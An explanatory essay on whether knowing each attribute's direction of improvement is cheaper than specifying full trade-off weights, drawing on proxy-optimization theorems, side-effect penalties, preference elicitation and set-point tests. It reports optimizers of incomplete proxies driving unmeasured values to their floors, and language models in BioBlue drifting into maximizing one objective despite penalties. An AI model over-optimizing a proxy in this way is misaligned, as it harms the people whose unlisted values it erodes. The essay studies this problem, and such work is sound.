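# Is Knowing the Direction of Improvement Cheaper than Specifying Values in Full?

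## What does it mean to know the direction of improvement but not the weights?

Directional knowledge means knowing, for each thing that matters in a decision, whether more of it is better or worse, without knowing how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. A city council can be certain that cleaner air and shorter commutes are both good without knowing how many minutes of commuting a given cut in pollution is worth. Economists have worked with this kind of partial knowledge since Vilfredo Pareto's time, in the early 1900s. AI safety researchers have a more recent reason to be interested in it, which is that a powerful AI system's goal has to be expressed somehow, and writing down which way each thing should move looks much easier than writing down every exchange rate.

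### Attributes, weights and dominance

A small example from Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, works well for the definitions. An AI agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget, and two things matter: how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Each of these is an attribute, a measurable aspect of the world that affects how good the world is. Each has a direction, the sign of its effect on value when everything else stays fixed, and here both signs are positive. (Food waste would have a negative one. Count "waste avoided" instead and the sign flips, which is why the mathematics usually just assumes that more is better.)

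A trade-off weight is how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Write m for hundreds of meals a day and s for satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Cross and colleagues contrast a value function that counts one attribute double with a second function that doubles the other, and the same contrast applied to three made-up plans looks like this:

| Plan | Meals (m) | Satisfaction (s) | Value if 2m + s | Value if m + 2s |
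|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Making up for a hundred lost meals takes two points of satisfaction under 2m + s, but only half a point under m + 2s. A full value specification would list every attribute that matters, its direction, and all the trade-off weights, for every state the world might reach.

The plans also show the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. If the owner's true value is 2m + s, the ordinal information is the ranking of P over Q over R. Cardinal information also includes the sizes of the gaps. Here, the step from R to Q (2 points) is twice the step from Q to P (1 point). Squaring the three values gives 121, 100 and 64, which preserves the ranking but changes that ratio.

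Directional knowledge is much weaker than ordinal information. An owner who ranked every possible combination of meals and satisfaction would reveal the weights, because the difference between two combinations the owner regards as equally good gives the exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. Directions alone rank two combinations only when one is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

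One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Machine-learning researchers use the same definition for models with several training objectives, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies it to policies, the rules by which a model picks its outputs. Plans P and Q both dominate R, but neither dominates the other. Cross and colleagues build on the fact that if one state dominates another, every strictly monotone value function ranks it higher, whatever the weights. (A function is strictly monotone if it rises whenever one attribute rises and none falls.) If neither option dominates, some weights favour one and some the other, as the last two columns show for P and Q. So the directions alone can rank two options only when one dominates the other. Someone who ranks options only by dominance has an incomplete preference, which leaves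 P and Q unranked without treating them as equally good.

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates. At any point on it, the restaurant cannot gain on one attribute without losing on the other. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the frontier runs from a few superb meals to many low-quality ones. Cross and colleagues stress that it includes the point where the agent gives up customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, so reaching the frontier does not guarantee a good outcome.

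### Signs, overall judgments and gradients

People use "knowing the direction" for different kinds of knowledge, some much harder to acquire than others. For example, switching from plan P to plan Q loses a hundred meals and gains a point of satisfaction.

An owner who knows only the sign of each attribute's effect, plus or minus, cannot tell whether to switch, because switching improves one attribute and worsens the other. A direction-only rule is any decision rule that uses these signs but no trade-off weights.

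A different owner might be able to compare the restaurant before and after the switch and judge that it got worse overall. (Under 2m + s it did, from 11 to 10.) Such a judgment covers exactly the conflicts that signs leave open, and the owner can make it without a list of attributes. But the judgment comes only after the switch, and it does not identify which change made the restaurant worse. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth proposes a strategy of "chill optimization" that relies on such judgments, letting an optimizer run until things start to get worse. Neth concedes that people often can't tell when that happens.

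The gradient, or direction of steepest ascent, includes the trade-off weights. For 2m + s it is the pair (2, 1), which gives how fast value rises with meals and with satisfaction. Rescaling the gradient leaves the 2-to-1 ratio unchanged, so even its direction alone gives the trade-off. An owner who knows the gradient can compute the effect of the switch in advance (minus 2 plus 1, a loss of 1) and, for small changes, the effect of any other mix of gains and losses. However, the gradient gives only local weights. If satisfaction matters less once customers are already delighted, the gradient differs from state to state, and a full specification would need all of them.

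Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a quantity closely related to the gradient. They define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the rate at which value rises with it, divided by the rate at which it uses up resources. They prove that a human can bring the world to its best feasible state by repeatedly setting a robot to work on the most and least sensitive attributes while holding all the others fixed. Neth objects that measuring sensitivities in every state requires measuring true value, and that people who could do that wouldn't need a simplified goal. The objection seems right, and it applies to any scheme that requires a gradient but is presented as needing no weights.

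### What happens when the goal leaves things out

Designers rarely have anything like a full value specification. High-level human goals are difficult to express precisely in mathematics, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) observes, so in most applications developers give the optimizer a proxy for the true value function. Companies face a milder version of this problem. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify evaluates product changes. It rejects the popular solution of one combined score, partly because designing the score takes "prolonged research and strong alignment within the organization". It is presumably quicker to agree only that more listening is good and more crashes are bad.

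Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model how much harm an incomplete goal can do. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a floor below which it cannot go. The human's value function is continuous and strictly monotone in every attribute. So is a cost function, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget, which forces trade-offs. Because the human cannot list everything that matters, the robot gets a proxy that omits at least one attribute but is continuous and strictly monotone in those it names. The robot then moves the world through feasible states, by any route, towards the highest proxy value available. Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor there.

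The proof is by contradiction. If the process settled at a state where some unnamed attribute was still above its floor, lowering that attribute slightly would reduce the cost, because every attribute costs something, but would not change the proxy value, which does not depend on it. Since costs change continuously, the freed budget would allow a small enough increase in a named attribute. That would raise the proxy value while keeping the state feasible, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled at the highest available proxy value. The unnamed attribute must therefore be at its floor.

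This argument depends on the cost function, not on the true value function. The proof fails when lowering the unnamed attribute frees no resources, either because the attribute uses none or because two good things rise together, so that cutting one also cuts the other. Many things people value seem to rise and fall together, at least within the range of ordinary changes, so the theorem is best read as a result about worlds where every attribute competes with every other.

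The theorem also doesn't establish that the final state is bad. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. Value is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer whose proxy is happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Total value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises slightly from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

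Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds a condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact. In ordinary space, this means the set is closed and bounded, so states far enough away in any direction are either unaffordable or worth less than u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every u and every proxy that omits something, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes value down to u or lower, provided the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. Compactness leads to harm because the proxy reaches a maximum within the compact set, but trading a little of the unnamed attribute for a little more of a named one, as before, raises the proxy further. The maximizer of the proxy must therefore lie outside the set, where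 every feasible state is worth less than u.

Neth identifies two weaknesses in this result. The first is that it depends on the proviso about floors. The happiness-and-beauty example satisfies compactness, but the world that started at (2, 2) still came out ahead because beauty could not drop below zero. The second is that compactness rules out any value function with a worst possible level, though surely proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth shows that compactness depends on more than ordinal information by squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states and the optimizer's behaviour stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", depends only on the ranking. It requires that some unnamed attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its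 floor is worse than today. Given that, the first theorem is enough to show that if a proxy optimizer settles anywhere, it settles somewhere worse than the start. Actual Balance looks like the better condition, and it is easier to check against a real case.

A proxy can also go wrong when it includes every attribute but the designer guesses the weights, for example by using x + y when the correct function is a different weighted sum. Cross and colleagues use the term "tradeoff proxy" for a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but may weigh them differently than people do. If a designer knows all the directions but none of the weights, and must provide a single function to maximize, a tradeoff proxy is the best they can aim for.

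### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that picks content for users. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Value is the sum A + B + C + D. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited room on the screen by the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. An attribute's square rises with the attribute only when the attribute is not negative, so assume that none can fall below zero. The best feasible state then has all four attributes at 5, for a total value of 20.

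Ad revenue (A) is easy to measure, engagement quality (B) and diversity (C) are harder, and well-being (D) is extremely hard. In the example, the designers include A and B in the proxy and leave out C and D. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. Suppose A and B start at 2 and C and D at 6. The total is 16 and the squares sum to 80, so there is some slack.

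Now let an optimizer maximize A + B. If it uses up the slack first and then cuts C and D evenly to make room, the total climbs to 20, and for a while the proxy seems to work. But the optimizer continues until A and B are about 7.07 each and C and D are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than before optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their simulation, and true value eventually dropped for every other pair of named attributes as well.

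### The one-sided rule

One remedy in the same paper is for the robot to leave the unnamed attributes unchanged. With C and D frozen at 6, any gain in A + B is a gain in total value. A looser, one-sided rule lets the optimizer raise attributes but not lower the protected ones below a baseline, usually the starting state. This rule requires slightly more knowledge than freezing, because the designer must know which direction is an improvement for each protected attribute.

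Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explored an early version of this idea in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted agents to carry out a task without breaking things along the way, and compared penalizing every change from a baseline ("absolute difference") with penalizing only decreases ("truncated difference"). They measured decreases in how easily the agent could still reach various states, not in attributes like diversity. A large enough reward could also outweigh their penalty, whereas a one-sided rule forbids decreases outright. They also found that the starting state can be a poor baseline when the world changes by itself. In their sushi restaurant example, an agent with that baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. The starting state is an adequate baseline for the recommender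 because nothing there changes unless the optimizer changes it.

The rule comes in two versions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In the named-weights version, the designers know how the named attributes trade off and protect only the other attributes. For the recommender, they maximize A + B while keeping C and D at 6 or above. The optimizer may cut ad revenue if engagement quality rises by more.

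In the no-weights version, the designers know no exchange rates, so they protect all four values by requiring A and B to stay at 2 or above and C and D at 6 or above. The optimizer may not give up revenue for engagement, however much engagement it would gain, and the rule doesn't specify which permitted improvement it should choose. Only this version is a direction-only rule. Both versions keep the total from ending below its starting value of 16, but they differ in how much they can add to it.

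Spotify's procedure for product changes comes close to the no-weights version. The company runs A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of an old and a new version of a product, and each metric has a desired direction. The core rule in Schultzberg and colleagues is to ship a change only if at least one success metric improves and no guardrail metric deteriorates by more than a set margin. In one of their examples, the goal is more minutes of music. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts, and a rise in the share of users who experience a crash counts as deterioration. This rule is dominance with a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because a noisy experiment cannot establish that a change was exactly zero. Someone still has to decide how large a loss to tolerate on each metric, which involves a little weighing.

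Others in the same business keep the weights. *AgentX* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that propose, code and test changes to the recommender of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In three weeks, they turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. The system combines several business objectives into one weighted score and avoids rejecting a change over a single metric, on the grounds that noise would cause good changes to be thrown out. Severe deterioration still blocks a change, while moderate deterioration sends it to a review, where it can pass if the gain is large enough.

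## How much cheaper is it to state directions than weights?

A set of weights like Kuaishou's takes more work to state than a set of directions like Spotify's, because it contains more information and people may find it harder to state reliably.

### Bits and questions

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The simplest case to count is linear value, where a state's value is a weighted sum of its d attributes, like 2m + s for the restaurant. Stating the directions means marking each attribute plus or minus. There are 2^d ways to do that, so the directions take d bits, or 10 bits for ten attributes.

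Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer can state d − 1 of the weights as fractions of the largest. At precision ε, each fraction has about 1/ε possible values, so specifying one takes about log₂(1/ε) bits and specifying them all takes about (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) bits. For ten attributes at 1% precision, that is 9 × 6.64, or about 60 bits.

The figure depends somewhat on how the weights are counted. Suppose the designer instead divides 100 percentage points among the ten attributes. There are about 4.26 trillion ways to do this, so specifying one takes 42 bits. The weights therefore take four to six times as many bits as the directions, in addition to the 10 bits for the signs. More precision raises this ratio (0.1% instead of 1% raises 60 bits to 90), but more attributes hardly change it, because both bit counts grow in proportion to d.

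Sixty bits is still very little, since sixty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can supply it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a learner who already knows that every weight is positive and may ask which of two options a person prefers. The learner's algorithm keeps track of which weights are still possible and constructs two options, each of which would be better under roughly half of them, so each answer removes about half the possibilities. In the restaurant, the learner might first ask whether a hundred extra meals are better than one extra point of satisfaction, then try two points or half a point, depending on the answer. If the person never makes a mistake, the number of questions grows as d·log(√d/ε), where d is the number of attributes and ε is the allowed error, measured as the straight-line distance between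 the true and estimated weights. For ten attributes and an error of 0.01, the steps in the proof come to about 65 questions. No method could do much better, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

The learner has to choose the questions well, though. Ge and colleagues also prove that if one option in every pair beats the other on every attribute, no number of answers will reveal the weights. The directions alone determine the answers for such pairs, so the learner gets information about weights only from pairs in which each option beats the other on some attribute.

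Even when the pairs contain conflicts, picking them at random is wasteful. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) consider a person who ranks n options, each described by d numbers, by how close they are to some ideal point. Ranking by a linear value function is a special case. If there are a thousand options with ten attributes each and we assume nothing about the person's taste, any of the 1000! possible orders could be right, and finding the right one takes about 8,530 bits. Under the ideal-point assumption, the number of possible orders grows only as n^(2d), so the lower bound falls to 2d·log₂ n, about 200 comparisons (nearer 170 with the constant factors included).

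Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes within a constant factor of that bound on average. It adds the options one at a time and asks about a pair only if earlier answers don't already determine its order. When it reaches the k-th option, the chance that any given pair is still undetermined is about 1 in k². If someone instead picks pairs at random, their theorem implies that even a 50% chance of determining the full order requires asking about at least 93% of all 499,500 pairs.

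All these counts are for a person who answers without error. For people who sometimes choose the worse option, Ge and colleagues have the learner repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer on the closest comparison that matters. Specifying weights therefore takes many more answers than the bit counts indicate.

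Suppose the best possible state is worth 1 and the worst 0. Suppose also that people pick the better of two options 73% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and that their accuracy follows the usual logistic curve as the gap changes. To find the sign of an attribute that carries a tenth of the total weight, the learner can compare its best level with its worst. That gap is 0.1, for which the formula gives about 19. To find ten weights to within 0.01, the learner has to resolve gaps of about 0.003, where people are right only 50.8% of the time, and the formula gives about 14,400. Both figures leave out a similar multiplying factor. The sixfold difference has grown to more than 700-fold, but it shrinks quickly if rough weights are enough. At a precision of 0.05, the figure for weights is about 580.

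### Without the weighted sum

Linear value is a strong assumption, because it means a point of satisfaction is worth the same whether the restaurant serves ten people or a thousand. To see what happens without it, suppose each attribute is either present or absent, so that d attributes make 2^d possible bundles, and the designer has to rank all the bundles without ties.

Three attributes make 8 bundles, which can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways. If all three attributes are good, every bundle must rank above any smaller bundle it contains, and only 48 rankings satisfy this. In all 48, the full bundle comes first and the empty one last. In 36 of them, all three pairs rank above all three single attributes (3! orders of the pairs times 3! orders of the singles). In the other 12, one pair ranks below the single attribute it leaves out.

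With four attributes, 1,680,384 rankings out of 16!, or about 20.9 trillion, survive. Mathematicians call such rankings linear extensions of the Boolean lattice, and *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (2017) gives the exact number for up to seven attributes. Converted into bits, the counts look like this:

| Attributes | Bundles | Bits in a full ranking | Bits still missing once directions are known | Share that directions supply |
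|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 3 | 8 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 44.3 | 20.7 | 53% |
| 5 | 32 | 117.7 | 63.7 | 46% |
| 6 | 64 | 296.0 | 176.6 | 40% |
| 7 | 128 | 716.2 | 457.8 | 36% |

The share keeps falling and tends to zero. Two different bundles of the same size never dominate each other, so directions don't determine their order. Anyone can build a valid ranking by putting larger bundles above smaller ones and ordering bundles of the same size in any way. As d grows, most bundles contain close to d/2 attributes, so these arbitrary choices make up an ever larger part of the ranking.

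The mathematicians Graham Brightwell and Prasad Tetali showed that this simple construction accounts for nearly all the freedom there is. *Computing linear extensions for polynomial posets subject to algebraic constraints* (2020) describes their result as settling the question for practical purposes. If Q(d) is the number of rankings that respect the directions, then for large d

log₂ Q(d) / 2^d ≈ log₂ C(d, d/2) − 1.5·log₂ e,

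where C(d, d/2) is the number of bundles of the middle size. A full ranking takes about d − 1.44 bits per bundle. Subtracting one from the other, directions supply roughly ½·log₂ d + 1.05 bits per bundle. The total grows in proportion to d and the contribution of directions only with its logarithm, so the share is at most about 17% for 20 attributes and 4% for 100.

In the table, the signs of four attributes seem to remove 23.6 of the 44.3 bits, although four plus or minus signs hold only 4 bits. Most of the reduction comes from the monotonicity assumption that each attribute has a single direction whatever else is in the bundle. Without it, whether adding an attribute is better is a separate question for each of the 8 combinations of the other three, which makes 32 questions in all. The assumption makes the 8 answers for each attribute the same.

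We can separate the two effects by counting the rankings that are monotone for some pattern of signs, without fixing which. There are 16 patterns and 1,680,384 rankings for each, or 26,886,144 in total, about one in 778,000 of the original rankings. The assumption that each attribute has a fixed direction therefore removes 19.6 bits, and the signs remove another 4. With seven attributes, the assumption removes 251 bits and the signs 7. Stating directions seems to take little information because someone has already established that the attributes have directions, and the count leaves out the work of listing suitable attributes.

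For a similar reason, weights take little information to specify in the linear case. Of the 48 rankings for three attributes, only 12 can come from a weighted sum. The three weights have 6 possible orders, and for each order the two smaller weights together either exceed the largest or don't. With four attributes, a weighted sum allows 336 of the 1,680,384 rankings. A designer who can safely assume linearity has therefore already settled most of the ranking, and the weights add only a modest amount of information. Without linearity, there is no short list of weights to state, and the gap between directions and a full specification grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

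### Prices that move and orderings that don't

Bit counts also assume that people have the answers and can report them. There is fairly strong evidence that people lack stable trade-offs. In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students looked at six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase. A maximum price is an exchange rate between a product and money, so it is a kind of trade-off weight.

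The arbitrary digits had a large effect on these prices. Students with above-median digits stated prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students put a higher price on the keyboard than on a trackball, and on the highly rated wine than on the lesser one. These are easy comparisons between similar goods, where one option is close to being better in every respect. The experiment doesn't establish that the students could have ranked wine against keyboards as reliably.

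The later experiments replaced products with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for participants to remember. Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second scream to 132 participants, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another the same about 50 cents, and asked a third nothing. All three groups then named their own prices for noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group 40 cents, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. All groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were stable. People were therefore consistent about amounts of one bad thing even when its exchange rate against money was arbitrary.

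A third experiment, with 90 students, comes closest to testing the two kinds of knowledge side by side. The noises lasted up to ten minutes, and the starting figure again came from social security numbers. Students with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers $3.55. The researchers then asked everyone to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk has gone off. The starting figure had no detectable effect on where students ranked the noise.

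Even signs can be unreliable. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers question whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant, drawing on the scene in which Tom persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat. If they are right, the directions of some attributes are as easy to manipulate as prices, and a designer who asks people for signs will sometimes record answers that reflect how the question was framed.

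### Weights that depend on how the analyst asks

Decision analysts, who help people choose by scoring options on several attributes, face a more technical version of this problem. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. The weight for price then has to depend on how much the prices differ. If the gap between the cheapest and most expensive cars halves, each point on the price scale is worth half as much money, so the weight for price should halve relative to the others.

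People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Researchers measure this with an index that equals 1 if someone adjusts fully and 0 if they ignore the range. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results from eight studies. One of them, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, has an average index of 0.34. The index also depends on how people are asked for their weights. For *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Monat's table gives an index of only 0.12 when people directly rated the importance of each attribute. The index was 0.62 for swing weighting, which asks how much a move from worst to best matters on one attribute compared with another, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for methods that asked for explicit trade-offs.

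A car purchase in Monat's paper shows how much this can distort a choice. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord is the best of three cars on everything except price, but it costs $16,100 against $15,900 for the Cavalier. After rescaling, that $200 difference counts as the full 10 points. With unadjusted weights, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0. With fully adjusted weights, which put price at 0.179, the Cavalier scores 1.8 and the Accord 8.2. With the weights Monat lists for an index of 0.62, the level that swing weighting reached, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

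Monat is more hopeful, concluding from the same data that people do have stable weights but think of them in terms of the whole range they can imagine, not the options in front of them. Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for instance by asking what price would deserve a 0 and what price a 10. That might work, but the result would then depend on the buyer's choice of endpoints, which also have to be elicited, whereas a buyer can state that cheaper is better without choosing any.

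The way an analyst divides up the attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weigh the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when the researchers described it in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests this happens because people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. An objective split into two attributes would then start with twice the weight of an objective described by one.

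The evidence on splitting attributes is less clear than the evidence on ranges. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that group averages don't describe individuals and drift towards equal weights anyway, so a splitting effect in the averages may not be a bias that each person has. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change which attribute ranks as more important. Whatever the mechanism, the weights depend on how the attributes are presented, which should make no difference. If only directions are stated, splitting "good service" into speed and courtesy just replaces one plus sign with two.

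### Choosing, matching and scoring

If direct questions about weights are unreliable, an analyst could infer the weights from choices, as in the algorithm of Ge and colleagues, but choices and direct statements imply different weights. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes, one with 500 expected casualties a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 at $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

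Picking that programme means paying an extra $43 million to avoid 70 casualties, or about $614,000 each. Most choosers accepted that price and almost none of the people who filled in a number did, although both groups presumably agreed that fewer casualties and lower costs are better. The usual explanation is that choosing leads people to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute, while filling in a number makes them trade one quantity against the other. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found the same split more generally. Choices and strength-of-preference judgments favoured the more important attribute most, rating scales less, and matching (filling in a number) and monetary valuations least. The data don't show which method is correct. An analyst could therefore ask 65 well-chosen questions, recover a precise set of weights,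 and still get different weights from the same people by asking for numbers.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) examines the speed and error of scoring and comparing in seven experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, 100 workers received the same items in one of two forms, chosen at random. Some gave every item a number, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger one. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

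Direct comparisons had fewer errors than scores in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time and workers who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%. Scoring also took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the two kinds of answer have different kinds of random error, so scores don't necessarily contain everything that comparisons do, even though anyone can put scores in order. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

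Most of these tasks involved a single quantity with a true answer, so they are only indirect evidence about values. The closest task to a judgment with several attributes was rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. On that task, workers disagreed with each other almost as often when comparing (29% of the time) as when scoring (31%). One task is too few to draw a conclusion from, but the result is consistent with the idea that comparing is easy when one option is clearly better and gets harder when the attributes conflict.

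Even when comparisons have fewer errors per answer, they don't always produce a better final estimate, because each comparison contains less information than a score. When Shah and colleagues pooled the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons gave much better estimates of city distances (a squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for scores). Scores did very slightly better for counting spelling mistakes (0.350, against 0.358 for comparisons), where the error rates per answer had been close. Comparisons still recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks that the researchers analysed this way.

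Scores can be useful even if nobody knows how to interpret them. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) imagine two reviewers who are each randomly assigned one of two papers to score. The reviewers' scales may differ in any way, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. Rankings can't help identify the better paper, because neither reviewer has compared the two, so one can only guess and be right half the time. Always picking the paper with the higher score is no better in the worst case, since one reviewer may be more generous. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

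A randomized rule does better than guessing which of two papers is better. It picks the paper with the higher score with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores. Suppose the papers are really worth 0.8 and 0.3, and one reviewer reports the true value while the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, so the worse paper scores higher, but only by 0.5. If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, so the better paper scores higher by 1.5. Using one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule picks the better paper a third of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second, or 57% overall if the two cases are equally likely. The same reasoning works for any pair of scales.

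This refutes the common belief that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond their order. But the guaranteed advantage can be tiny. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule reduced errors by about 9% relative to guessing. Wang and Shah also restrict their claim to settings like peer review, where people take their time. They accept that in quick online tasks, a person's scores may not agree with their own rankings, and that rankings are often faster and easier to give.

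## What must already be known before a direction can be stated?

Someone must list ten attributes and check that the direction of improvement for each holds in every state of the world an optimizer might bring about before those directions can be stated in only 10 bits.

### A list of things people can measure

Suppose the designers of the recommender overlooked a fifth attribute, users' sleep, which adds to value and competes for the same budget as the other four. Sleep starts at 4 and the others at their earlier levels, for a total of 20. The designers apply the no-weights version of the one-sided rule to the four attributes they know about. An optimizer can then cut sleep to zero and use the freed budget to raise revenue and engagement from 2 to about 3.74 each. Two of the four listed attributes have risen and none has fallen, so the new state dominates the old one on the designers' list,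 even though the true total has dropped to about 19.5.

Naming an attribute doesn't help much unless someone can also measure it, and people often measure a stand-in instead. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by counting publications. More publications is the right direction if the papers stay as significant and original as before. But the department doesn't measure significance or originality, so if it maximizes the count, it will flood journals with variations of the same paper.

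Dropping the weights makes each entry on the list easier to specify, but the list has to be just as long. Neth's "ideal proxy loss" can measure how much a missing entry matters. It is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state where a proxy optimizer ends up. In the happiness-and-beauty example, that is 6.64 minus 4.25, so it would be worth sacrificing up to about 2.4 units of value to optimize the true function instead of happiness alone. Calculating the loss exactly requires the true value function, so in practice a designer could only guess at it.

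### When more stops being better

A direction also has to stay the same however much of the attribute there already is. It doesn't for room temperature, blood sugar or the dose of a drug. Each has a set point, or best level, and once it reaches that level, raising it further makes things worse.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, built tests around set points in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024). In the simplest test, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid and more food is always better. Three versions of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored between 19.86 and 19.88, almost as much as an agent with hand-written rules (19.90). An agent that moved at random scored 0.85. Another test penalizes the agent for having too much food in its stomach as well as too little. The hand-written rules still scored 8.20, but the DQN agents scored about −91, no better than moving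 at random (−90.75). These scores don't explain why the DQN agents failed, but they do show that an algorithm can do very well when more is always better and still fail when it has to keep to the right amount.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) dropped the grid and tested two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each of 100 steps, the model chooses how much to consume. Every unit earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of distance. If the level is 10 above target, consuming one more unit earns 1 point and loses 110. With one quantity to regulate, the models had no trouble waiting without consuming. With several objectives, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into maximizing one of them, although they could see the penalties. Today's much stronger models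 may well do better.

A designer can make the signs constant again by splitting the attribute. Pihlakas scores "too little food" and "too much food" separately, and less of each is always better. But the designer must know the set point to split the attribute. On a scale with 100 levels, specifying a set point takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, as much as one trade-off weight at 1% precision. If all ten attributes had set points, stating their directions would take 66 bits, slightly more than the 60 bits for the weights. The directions still wouldn't determine whether two degrees too warm is better than two degrees too cold.

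Rough knowledge of the set point is easier to get than exact knowledge, and it is often enough. Someone who knows only that the ideal temperature is between 18 and 22 degrees can be sure that going from 14 to 16, or from 30 to 28, is an improvement. The direction is uncertain only inside the range. The danger is an optimizer with the instruction "warmer is better", which will keep heating the room past the top of the range.

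Other attributes eventually stop helping but never become harmful. In Pihlakas's example, an extra right shoe is worth almost nothing without a left one to match. Value is monotone in right shoes but not strictly monotone, so one option can dominate another without being any better.

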